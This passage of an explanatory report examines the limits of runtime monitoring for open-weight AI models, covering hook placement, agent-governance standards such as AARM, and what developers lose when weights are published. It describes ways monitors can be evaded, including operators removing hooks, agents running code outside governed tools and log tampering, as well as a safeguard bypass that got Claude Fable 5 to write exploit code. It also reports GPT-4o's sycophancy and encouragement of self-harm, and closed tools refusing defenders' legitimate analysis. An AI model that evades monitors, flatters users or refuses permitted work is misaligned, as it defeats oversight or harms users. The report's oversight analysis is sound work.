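# Monitoring open-weight AI models when no platform cooperates: the limits of runtime governance

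## Background: who runs a model, and who can watch it

Runtime governance means checking or enforcing rules on an AI model while people are using it, as opposed to before its release. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests and logs of what an AI agent has done. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, the company installs the filters and keeps the logs. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the person who runs it decides whether to include any such measure.

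*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international exchange among AI safety scientists, puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. It also gives "unmonitorable misuse" as one reason countries share an interest in managing the risks of open-weight models.

### Weights and the runtime

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, and they then determine how it responds to an input. The file can't run by itself, so a separate program, called the runtime, has to load the weights, feed in the user's text, do the arithmetic and return the result.

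One widely used runtime is llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how it works. The program loads the weights, manages the computer's memory and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it moves billions of weights from memory to the processor, and on an ordinary computer this often limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. Llama.cpp reduced the amount of data to move by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a common laptop.

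The runtime has more to do when the model works as an agent, pursuing a task with tools and little human guidance. The model still only produces text. If that text contains a request for a web search or a payment, software around the weights carries out the action and feeds the result back in. In the broad sense, the runtime includes this software. A hook is a point in the runtime where outside software can inspect a step and perhaps stop or change it, such as just before a request reaches the model or a payment goes out. Runtime monitoring means observing a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. The monitor may be a person reading logs, a simple program, or a guard model, which is a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs.

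Someone who uses a model through its developer's servers has no access to the weights or the runtime. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one where text goes in through an interface, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes out. The procedure may include one model or several, with further processing before and after. The company can inspect all of this, but the user can't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that such a company can put content filters around its model and enforce its rules of use, because it controls every point of access. When someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine, they can see and change each step, while the developer sees nothing.

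### Open weights and open source

People often call downloadable models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because they come with a restrictive licence and without the training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

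The same work sets out seven levels of access. Google's Flamingo is at the closed end because outsiders cannot use it at all. Models that people can reach through an application or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests) come next, followed by downloadable models. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, is near the open end. Its weights, data and code are all available, but its licence restricts what people may do with them.

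Most of these distinctions matter little for monitoring. *How Open Must Language Models be* counts a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who has these can run the model in private. The training data would help that person study or rebuild the model, but is not needed to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights because access to them lets other people repurpose a model. An open-weight model is therefore any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer has published.

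### From training to use

The developer of an open-weight model is the organisation that trains it and publishes its weights. For GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from 2026, the developer is Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the release. Z.AI wrote that document with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so the account is partly the developer's own. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, citing its potential for harmful as well as useful work. It then gave broader access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

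Developers normally publish weights on a model hub, a download site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. Suppose a travel company downloads GLM-5.3 from a hub and builds a booking assistant with it. The travel company is the deployer, because it runs the model and chooses the software around it. Its customers, who type questions into the assistant, are the users. If the company would rather not operate the model itself, it can pay a host, a firm that runs open-weight models for others on its own servers.

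Someone may also have fine-tuned the model after its release, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can make a model better at booking flights or stop it from refusing to help with a crime. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the fine-tuner as a separate role from the developer, deployer and user because each can defeat different controls.

One person can hold several of these roles. A hobbyist who downloads a model, fine-tunes it and chats with it at home is its fine-tuner, deployer and user, and no one else needs to be involved after the download.

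### Four ways to run the same weights

The same file can run in very different surroundings, and the surroundings settle who is in a position to watch.

| Where the model runs | Who owns the hardware | Who operates the runtime | Outside party in the path of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal machine | The user | The user | None |
| Company servers | The company | The company's staff | None |
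| Rented processors | A cloud company | The customer | The cloud company, beneath the runtime |
| Through a host | The host or its supplier | The host | The host |

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which rely on llama.cpp, have made it much easier to run a model on a personal machine. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, examined why people do so. Members compared local models with commercial APIs, which they saw as opaque, unstable and bad for privacy. The study also found that a steep learning curve, weaker performance and a lack of hardware hold people back. Hardware matters most for the largest open-weight models, which Tse and colleagues note take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. A laptop owner can run a small model unobserved but cannot yet run the strongest ones.

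Organisations have their own reasons to keep a model in-house. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a service for a hospital with 10,000 employees, which needed to process patient records without removing the patients' identities first. The service's designers divided the network, set firewall rules on the machine and continuously checked that the system remained isolated. The setup passed automated tests that assumed an attacker had already got in. The hospital monitors the system closely, but the barriers that keep patient data in would also block reports to an outside monitor unless the hospital made an exception.

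Many institutions mix hosting options. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), on Dutch universities, finds that local hosting gives an institution more control over data, access and the choice of model, but requires more staff, equipment and security work. It describes a hybrid that combines local machines, shared infrastructure and commercial services, depending on the task. A university can therefore be the operator for some requests and only a customer for others.

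When a customer rents processors from a cloud company, the company owns the machine, but the customer runs the model, installing the runtime and deciding what it records. When a customer uses a host instead, the host controls the runtime too. The host can then filter and log requests much as a closed developer can, but only for customers who choose to use it. Agents complicate this because a customer may get only the model's answers from the host and use its own software to carry out the agent's actions. For example, the host may see the model's request to make a payment, while the customer's software makes the payment.

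### Before release and at runtime

Governance before release covers the decisions a developer makes while it still controls the weights, such as which data to train on, which tests to run and whether to publish. The law has concentrated on this period. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari compared the Act's threshold with those in a since-revoked US executive order and in Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes an obligation based on the computing a model uses once it is in service.

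Runtime governance covers what those thresholds do not. Ansari sorts twenty possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification (such as confirming which model is running) and enforcement, and judges that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. That count applies to large commercial providers and, by Ansari's own analysis, holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

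Some measures have both a pre-release and a runtime component. A developer may decide before release to publish a guard model with the weights, but the guard model works only if the deployer switches it on, so it counts as runtime governance. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a pre-release measure because it changes the weights, even though the refusals appear later.

The distinction matters when adapting rules written for closed models. Tse and colleagues started from a general framework that manages intermediate risks by checking customers' identities, restricting what passes through the API and overseeing where customers deploy the model. All three measures require the developer to control the interface between model and user, and the developer loses that control when it publishes the weights.

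### The argument in five premises

An operator that provides hooks and lets a monitor use them is a cooperating platform. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, presents a detailed design for watching company agents at seven points in their work, and is frank that it "assumes runtime cooperation". The design cannot make a runtime expose a hook that it lacks; Tallam calls this its most consequential dependency on anything outside its control. For a business governing its own agents that is an engineering problem. For a society that wants to know what strangers do with a downloaded model, it leads to a more general argument:

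1. A monitor sees only what passes through a hook.
2. Whoever operates the runtime decides whether hooks exist.
3. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone be the operator, and nobody can undo the publication.
4. Nothing in the weights can compel the operator to keep a monitor.
5. The people whose use most needs watching are the least likely to choose it.

Hence runtime governance reaches only those operators who are willing, or whom someone can compel.

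The first two premises also apply to closed models. A company that serves its own model decides what to monitor, but it is a single, identifiable company with a reputation to protect. Under the third premise, an open-weight model can have many operators. The fourth rules out weights that work only with a monitor, which would take the decision away from the operator.

The fifth claim is about people, and it determines how much the conclusion matters. If dangerous users accepted monitoring as readily as everyone else, the gap in coverage would still exist but would be fairly harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more cautious claim that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

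The hospital is a willing operator because it monitors its model for its own reasons. An operator is compellable if a regulator, court or supplier can find it and put pressure on it, as is likely to be the case for a host with paying customers. The hobbyist at home may be neither willing nor compellable.

The argument covers only monitors attached to the runtime. Its conclusion does not apply to what developers can decide before they publish a model, or to what receiving systems can observe. A receiving system is a third party's system on which an agent acts, such as a bank, a website or a DNA supplier. When an agent tries to move money, for example, the bank can observe the attempt without help from whoever runs the agent.

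## What a hook is, and why runtime standards depend on one

The argument's first two premises are that monitoring depends on hooks and that hooks depend on the operator. They need little elaboration for a chatbot, because a monitor can observe only the question and the answer. An agent takes many steps between the two, and designs for governing agents differ over which steps a monitor needs to observe, where to place it, and which parts of the system must be trusted. Both premises need some refinement to account for these choices.

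### One invoice, seven places to look

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent in its accounts department, and an employee asks it to pay a printing firm's invoice for €4,800. The agent finds the invoice in the company mailbox, looks up the printing firm in the supplier ledger, sends a payment order to the bank and marks the invoice as paid. Applied to this invoice, the seven hooks in Tallam's architecture, or mediation points, look like this:

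| Mediation point | What the agent is doing | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | Settling on the steps: find, look up, pay, update the ledger | Whether the steps are acceptable taken together |
| Context retrieval | Searching the mailbox | Whether the search stays within this supplier's messages |
| Tool selection | Choosing the payment tool | Whether this agent may use the tool for this task |
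| Argument generation | Filling in the amount and account number | Whether they match the invoice and the ledger |
| Action commit | Sending the order to the bank | Whether the payment has the approval it needs |
| Output return | Reading the bank's reply | Whether the reply is genuine and safe for the agent to act on |
| Audit emission | Closing the record of the payment | Whether the record is complete and signed |

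Tool selection and argument generation are separate because an agent may be allowed to make payments in general but not a particular one. Action commit is the important boundary because blocking a payment before then only means not sending a message, while reversing it later means someone has to get the money back.

Ordinary access-control software either allows or denies a request. Tallam proposes six interruptions, each of which could apply to the invoice. The monitor can *narrow* the agent's permissions so that, while handling this invoice, it can pay suppliers but can't edit their bank details. It can *modify* the order, for instance by replacing an account number the agent copied from an email with the one in the ledger. It can *escalate* the decision to a person, as Tallam's banking example requires for every transfer, because nobody can silently reverse an executed payment. It can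 *pause* the agent while it rechecks the agent's authority. It can *defer* the payment until another condition is met, such as a security check on the machine, with a deadline after which it decides again. And it can *roll back* the agent to an earlier checkpoint and undo what it can, which here could mean removing the "paid" mark from the ledger but not retrieving the €4,800. Because some actions can't be undone, Tallam asks companies to decide in advance which ones are reversible and to require explicit authorisation for the rest.

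These interruptions require different things of the runtime. To pause an agent, the runtime must save the agent's state and later resume from it. To modify an order, it must accept a substitute for what the model wrote. Rollback needs a checkpoint from before the payment and an undo operation in every system the agent has touched, and Tallam concedes that current runtimes fall furthest short on rollback. A hook that only copies each step to a log supports none of the six interruptions.

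### The hook that every runtime has

Current runtimes expose the seven points unevenly. All of them expose action commit, because it coincides with the tool call, when the software around the model has to act on the model's behalf. Few expose plan formation, and the availability of the three points between these two varies by runtime. This unevenness causes the dependence on runtime cooperation that Tallam concedes.

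Plan formation is hard to expose partly because many agents never produce a separate plan. In some designs, one component writes a plan and another carries it out, so a monitor can read the plan as it passes between them. In others, the agent works in a single loop and decides each step as it goes, and the plan is just the text the model is about to generate. According to Tallam, framework developers could make planning a distinct event that other software can intercept, or someone could find a way to reconstruct the plan from the visible steps. Neither remedy exists yet in a general form.

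The effect of the missing hook depends on whether the monitor keeps a record of earlier tool calls. Suppose a fraudster, posing as the printing firm, emails the wholesaler to say that the firm's bank details have changed. The agent reads the email, updates the ledger and pays the invoice, and it has permission for each step. A monitor at plan formation could detect a plan to change a supplier's account number and then pay into the new account, and could stop it before either happened. A monitor that checks each tool call in isolation would let both through. A monitor at action commit that keeps a record of earlier calls might miss the ledger change but still block the payment, which would leave the fraudster's account number in the ledger.

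For the same reason, one should read Tallam's measure of coverage with some care. It is the fraction of the seven intervention points that a runtime exposes, so a runtime that exposes only action commit scores one seventh. Tallam doesn't consider the points equally valuable, and the fraction doesn't estimate how much harm a monitor would catch. A system that can intervene only at action commit, and can answer only yes or no, does the same job as the policy engines that companies already use to accept or refuse requests.

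Tallam built the core of the proposed engine and tested it with simulated agents and simulated controls for networks, identities, devices and data. Under the design, nobody can delegate more authority than they hold, so an employee who isn't allowed to pay invoices can't create an agent that is. The engine worked out the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on extra authority. A decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, while a typical agent action takes from 100 milliseconds to several seconds.

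Another test measured how often deletions from the log could be detected. Each entry carried a fingerprint of the entry before it, so removing one would break the chain. Over 2,000 trials, each with one deleted entry, this method caught 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the very end of the log, where no later entry carried the missing entry's fingerprint. Adding a periodic signature on the latest fingerprint raised the figure to 100%.

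All of this is evidence that the engine decides correctly and quickly once a runtime consults it. No test included an operator who didn't want the runtime to consult it. Tallam lists five kinds of adversary: malicious or compromised users, people who plant instructions in content that the agent reads, compromised tools, rogue agents, and insiders who misuse their authority. The organisation that runs the runtime isn't among them, and the design places the engine inside the trusted part of the system. The log also depends on that trust. Tallam notes that someone who obtains the signing key, or who can suppress the periodic signature, could still tamper with the records. An operator who runs everything on one machine can obtain the key and suppress the signature.

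### Stopping a payment and finding it afterwards

A more abstract treatment helps to separate two things that people often want from a monitor. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a company's rules as functions that score an agent's next step. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Each policy *j* takes four inputs and returns the probability that the step would break a rule:

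π<sub>j</sub>(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the identity of the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the step it now proposes, and Σ holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as what the company's other agents have read. For the fraudulent invoice, P would include the change to the ledger and s would be the payment order. Access control is a special case that looks only at A and the type of action, which is why it can't catch a harmful sequence of permitted steps. When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores:

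v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

If a fraud policy gives the payment a score of 0.2 and a spending policy gives it 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The company chooses the thresholds at which the engine lets a step pass, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. The formula treats the policies as independent, and many low scores can together block a step that no single score would justify blocking. Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems often use rough severity scores instead of real probabilities because there are too few labelled records to calibrate them.

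The input that matters for hooks is s, the proposed step, because an engine can score it only if the runtime hands it over and then waits. Kaptein and colleagues call this prospective mode, and it can prevent a violation. In retrospective mode the engine reads the log after the step is complete, so it can raise an alarm but can't block anything. In the invoice example, prospective mode stops the payment, whereas in retrospective mode the wholesaler learns the next morning that the money has gone. Kaptein and colleagues clearly prefer prospective mode, but they point out that an organisation has only retrospective mode when it doesn't control the environment in which the agent runs, for example when it buys an agent service that supplies logs but no hooks.

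Detection therefore needs cooperation too, though less of it, because the operator still has to keep a log and hand it over. Kaptein and colleagues write about agents within one organisation, where somebody always does this. With open-weight models, the monitor may be unable to identify the operator. Suppose the fraudster also uses an agent, running on a downloaded model at home, to research suppliers and write the emails. Nobody else has a hook to stop that agent, and nobody will receive its log. The wholesaler sees only an email, though its bank may notice an odd payment in its own records.

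Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish voluntary from enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent calls the policy engine itself and could skip the call, and enforced if no action can take place without passing through the engine. They think only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify. Their example of a working system comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. Its agents call the engine before each step, so compliance is enforced only if the surrounding framework prevents them from skipping the call.

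Even enforcement depends on the agent staying inside the governed environment. An agent that can write and run code might contact the bank directly instead of using the payment tool. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as an open problem and recommend restricting or isolating code execution in high-risk settings. They discuss only how the agent might get around the engine, and they assume that the organisation that installed the engine wants it to work.

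### What a monitor can see from where it sits

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the bank Barclays that collects three types of events: cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory; actions, such as calling a tool; and coordination, such as messaging another agent or asking a human for help. It then applies rules that match patterns across events. In one example that would suit the wholesaler well, someone with a manager's role must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of an agent requesting it, or the system reports a violation. This rule is useless if the runtime never reports the transfer. MI9 therefore assumes that, at the least, it receives events for actions and can pause or contain the agent.

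How much it receives beyond that depends on the software used to build the agent. Frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI provide callbacks, places where a developer can attach outside code. Wang and colleagues say in their main text that these support comprehensive monitoring, but in their list of integrations they describe LangChain as providing only "limited cognitive events". Software that simply wraps a company's API mainly exposes actions.

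In a test on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. A combination of two existing tools, OpenTelemetry for collecting events and Open Policy Agent for applying rules, detected 93.98%. Replacing OpenTelemetry with LangSmith, a tracing product, lowered detection to 68.52%. The two alternatives did not have MI9's cognitive events, so at least part of the gap reflects the data available to each system rather than how well it evaluated that data. Prevention rates were much lower, at 57.8% of attempted violations for MI9 and 11.6% and 2.0% for the alternatives.

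The evidence is thin, however, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results, and the test used no live agent or runtime. The ranking is plausible, but the percentages may not hold in a real accounts department.

A monitor's position matters as well as the number of events it receives. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that even advanced governance tools run in the same process as the agent they govern, and that many defences are optional hooks. Such a tool can inspect the amount and account number in a payment call, but it can't control the payment program once it starts, or any other program it launches. The paper proposes a mandatory layer outside the agent to check identities, incoming content, memory and actions. This layer would also compare the agent's permissions with its system calls, the requests a program makes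 to the operating system whenever it opens a file or a network connection.

Moving the monitor further from the agent has a price, which Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out for four possible positions:

| Position of the monitor | What the organisation must control | Resistance to bypass | What the monitor can understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | The network | High | Tool calls, but not the user's request unless someone passes it on |
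| Code inside the agent's software | The agent's code | Medium | The request, the history and the tool calls |
| Monitor in the operating system | The host machine | Very high | System calls, without their purpose |
| Hook inside a vendor's service | Only its own policy | Depends on the vendor | Whatever the vendor reveals |

At the operating-system level, the invoice payment appears as a network connection followed by some data, often encrypted. A monitor there can block a known malicious address but can't distinguish a payment to the printing firm from one to the fraudster. Errico recommends monitoring at this level only as a backstop for a monitor with more context. Zou and colleagues try to get the benefits of both by pairing a layer that interprets the agent's intentions with one that monitors system calls.

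The "very high" rating in the table describes how well the monitor resists evasion by the agent. According to Errico, evading a monitor in the operating system would take a flaw in the system's core or "running outside the monitored environment". Getting outside is difficult for an agent confined to one machine, but the machine's owner can choose not to install the monitor. The same qualification applies to the layer that Zou and colleagues call "non-bypassable".

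Errico's comparison also refines the second premise. "Whoever operates the runtime" covers control over the network, the code and the host, and in a large company different people may hold each of these. A security team can put a gateway in front of an agent that the accounts department built, whether or not the department agrees. On a personal machine, one individual controls all three, so the premise holds as stated.

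Open weights do help an operator who wants to monitor its agent. An organisation that hosts its own agent can use any position in the table, or several together. A customer of a closed agent service sees only what the vendor reveals, and Wang and colleagues warn that opaque APIs leave blind spots. The wholesaler could therefore monitor an agent built on downloaded weights more closely than one it rents.

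### What the standards assume

Errico's paper is also the basis of the most visible attempt at a standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an organisation that publishes security guidance for the technology industry, brought AARM into its research programme in April 2026 with the support of Vanta, where Errico works. The Alliance's announcement, *AARM* (2026), called the framework a work in progress and cautioned against overstating its maturity. Errico is now one of four co-chairs of the Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*, which is developing the threat model, conformance requirements and benchmarks, and invites vendors and buyers to join. Tallam is a member and discloses it. The leading architecture and the leading standard thus come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement about the importance of hooks is not independent confirmation.

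Version 1.0 of the specification, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), has six mandatory requirements. A system must:

- intercept every action before it happens, with no way around;
- keep track of the agent's stated task and earlier actions;
- judge each action against both a policy and that task;
- be able to allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or send it to a person for approval;
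- produce a receipt for each decision that reveals any later tampering;
- tie the receipt to the identity of the agent.

Three further requirements are recommendations, among them keeping an agent's permissions to the minimum that each action needs.

The specification defines runtime management as control during the execution of actions and explicitly excludes planning, so it doesn't require the plan-formation hook, which Tallam considers the most valuable of the seven. This makes the standard easier to adopt, because it relies on the one hook that every runtime has. It uses the record of earlier actions to make up for some of what a monitor can't see. In the false bank details case, a conforming system could still stop the payment, provided its policy linked the payment to the recent change in the ledger.

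The requirement that no action may bypass the monitor applies only to systems whose makers want to claim conformance, so anyone who has no use for the conformance label can ignore it. An applicant runs the system in production, compiles evidence and submits it to the working group, which allows up to 14 days for a report.

In the longer paper, Errico also treats the model, the agent's software, the user's instructions and any retrieved documents as potentially hostile, but trusts the monitor, the process by which people write its policies, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware. That division is sensible for a company worried about a manipulated agent, but a fraudster running a model on their own computer controls every component that Errico trusts.

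Errico states that AARM "cannot be deployed" when an organisation controls none of the network, code or host and the vendor offers no hook. As a fallback, the organisation can check requests at the tools and interfaces it provides itself, which gives partial coverage. The wholesaler could guard its own ledger in this way against an agent it rents, but it would learn nothing about what the agent did elsewhere.

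The Cloud Security Alliance has since drafted a plan, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), to build AARM into a broader framework with ten layers, in which AARM would enforce rules at runtime. Peer review of the draft closed on 10 July. Errico's plans for version 2.0 of the specification include coordination among several agents and guidance for long tasks. Both would extend what an operator can govern, but only if the operator is willing.

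### Missing hooks and refused hooks

A monitor can lack a hook because nobody has built one into the runtime, or because the operator could have one but doesn't want it. The two cases look the same from outside, since no records arrive in either, and the phrase "runtime cooperation" is loose enough to cover both.

A standard can do a lot to get missing hooks built. Errico describes a collective-action problem in which vendors have little reason to build hooks until customers ask for them, but customers can't ask for anything specific until a standard exists. With a shared specification, buyers can require hooks in their contracts. Errico's precedent is OAuth, a standard that lets people use an account with one service to get access to another. It spread because many companies could build to the same interface. AARM isn't at that stage because it doesn't yet define the format of the messages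 between a runtime and a monitor. Tallam similarly regards a standard interface for intercepting plans as the most useful thing the field could build.

Much of the software for running open-weight models, including llama.cpp, is open source, so a willing operator doesn't have to wait for a vendor to add a missing hook. The wholesaler's engineers could add it themselves without anyone's permission, though it would take work and they might do it badly.

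The fraudster has the same freedom to edit. Suppose every popular runtime shipped next year with all seven mediation points exposed and a monitor switched on by default. Many operators would leave it on, so monitoring would become more common, which would help where the danger is carelessness or a manipulated agent. But the fraudster could turn the monitor off, delete the hook from the source code or keep using last year's version. The model would work just as well, because none of these steps changes the weights.

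Some refusals are less firm than the fraudster's. A vendor may hold back hooks because they cost money to build or reveal how its product works, then change its mind when enough customers insist. A company may leave out a monitor because it slows the agent down, then add it when an insurer or regulator asks. In these cases the standard defines what customers, insurers and regulators can demand, but the pressure has to come from them, and it works only on an operator that would lose something by refusing.

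## What is lost when weights are published

The third premise is that publishing a model's weights lets anyone become its operator, and that nobody can undo the publication. A developer that serves its own model has several kinds of control over it. The developer loses control when it publishes the weights, but other operators can recover some of these kinds of control for the copies they run.

### Four powers over a model

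A company that runs its model only on its own servers can do four things:

- *See use*: find out what people ask the model to do and how it responds.
- *Refuse a user*: deny access to one person or group while others keep it.
- *Correct the model*: change its behaviour for everyone, either by replacing the weights or by changing the filters and instructions around them.
- *Withdraw the model*: end access for everyone.

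A company that doesn't know who its users are may be able to withdraw a model but not to refuse service to a particular person.

Z.AI keeps all four powers over people who use GLM-5.3 through its API, but it has none over the copy that the travel company used to build its booking assistant. Z.AI can't read what the company's customers type or bar any of them. It can publish a corrected version, but the company decides whether to install it. It can delete the file from the model hub, which stops new downloads from that page, but everyone who already has a copy keeps it and can upload it elsewhere.

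The travel company gains much of what Z.AI loses, and so does a host that offers GLM-5.3 to its customers. Each gains it only for its own copy:

| Power | What a host or deployer can do for its own copy | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Log its own customers' or employees' requests | Other copies, and patterns that appear only across several copies |
| Refuse a user | Close that person's account | The same person's use of another host or a private copy |
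| Correct the model | Install a new version, fine-tune the weights or add a filter | Copies whose operators don't know about the fault or don't mind it |
| Withdraw the model | Switch off its own service | Every other copy |

The travel company is in some ways better placed to correct faults than the customer of a closed model. It can fine-tune the weights itself without waiting for the developer, and keep the old version if the new one is worse. But it has to learn about a fault first, and Z.AI may not know whom to tell.

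The power to refuse a customer is the hardest to rebuild, because someone barred by one host can move to another or download the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a release gives everyone access at once, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's, with no way to exclude anyone. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who lack the skill to remove them. A licence can forbid such uses, but its restrictions may be dropped when someone uploads a modified version.

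### The update that OpenAI reversed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model it served through ChatGPT. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluators then found the model excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users, and found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users didn't have to install anything because OpenAI controlled the service.

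Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only have published a repaired version and asked people to switch. The number of downloads overstates the number of operators, since one automated system may fetch the same file many times. Even so, a great many people would have had to switch, and some would never have heard of the problem. Tse and colleagues add that many applications may share one base model, so an unrepaired flaw can make them all fail in similar ways.

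The comparison is about what OpenAI was able to do, and Casper and colleagues don't report a fault of this kind in gpt-oss-120b. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of downloaded models. The bad GPT-4o update and its repair reached users through the same channel, and users had as little say in one as in the other. Someone running a downloaded model gets neither, which matters to a hospital that has tested a particular version and to the members of r/LocalLLaMA who complained that commercial APIs were unstable.

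### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

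Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new guard model and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the time since the models' withdrawal at 18 days.

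Anthropic used all four powers in this episode. It had already required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It then withdrew both models, corrected Fable 5 and restored Mythos 5 to selected users. The correction was a filter outside the weights, which anyone running a private copy could have left out.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the directive arrived. The government could then have ordered Anthropic to delete the file and told American hubs and hosts to stop offering it. Casper and colleagues accept that such measures can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. The second part of the premise is therefore right about existing copies.

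It is less clear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from attackers.

The shutdown also harmed legitimate users. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter objecting that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Six weeks later, investigators of a break-in at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions,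 because closed American tools had refused to analyse the attacker's code. A developer's power to refuse requests or withdraw a model can therefore hurt defenders as well as attackers, which is why some defenders want downloadable models.

### What developers can learn after a download

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with officials, companies and researchers. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." According to the reviewed papers, monitoring is harder partly because checking how people use a model takes continuing resources, and an open-weight model may have no central organisation to do it.

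This is a record of informed opinion, with no estimate of how much use goes unseen. The passage on open-weight models is also short, partly because Rao and colleagues set out to cover the monitoring of particular systems and left aside how models spread.

Other findings suggest that developers of closed models also have an incomplete view of how their models are used. When a business builds a product on a closed model, the developer may not know what the product is for unless the business monitors its use and passes the information on. Privacy commitments to business customers may prevent the sharing of records. When people reach a model through someone else's product, publishing the weights therefore removes a view that was already partial.

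Tse and colleagues find that a developer loses certain controls on publication, three of which correspond closely to the powers above: restricting access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. The developer also loses control over labelling. A closed service can add a watermark or other identifying data to each image or text it produces, but the operator of a private copy can skip this step. If the developer has trained the model to mark its own output, fine-tuning can remove the mark.

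As a partial substitute, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study the abuse of similar closed models, examine modified versions of open models that people post publicly, and share warnings with one another. These methods can show what kinds of misuse to expect, but not who is responsible or how often it happens. Studying closed models also works only while some capable models remain closed and their developers keep monitoring them for abuse.

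### Use that developers did not see

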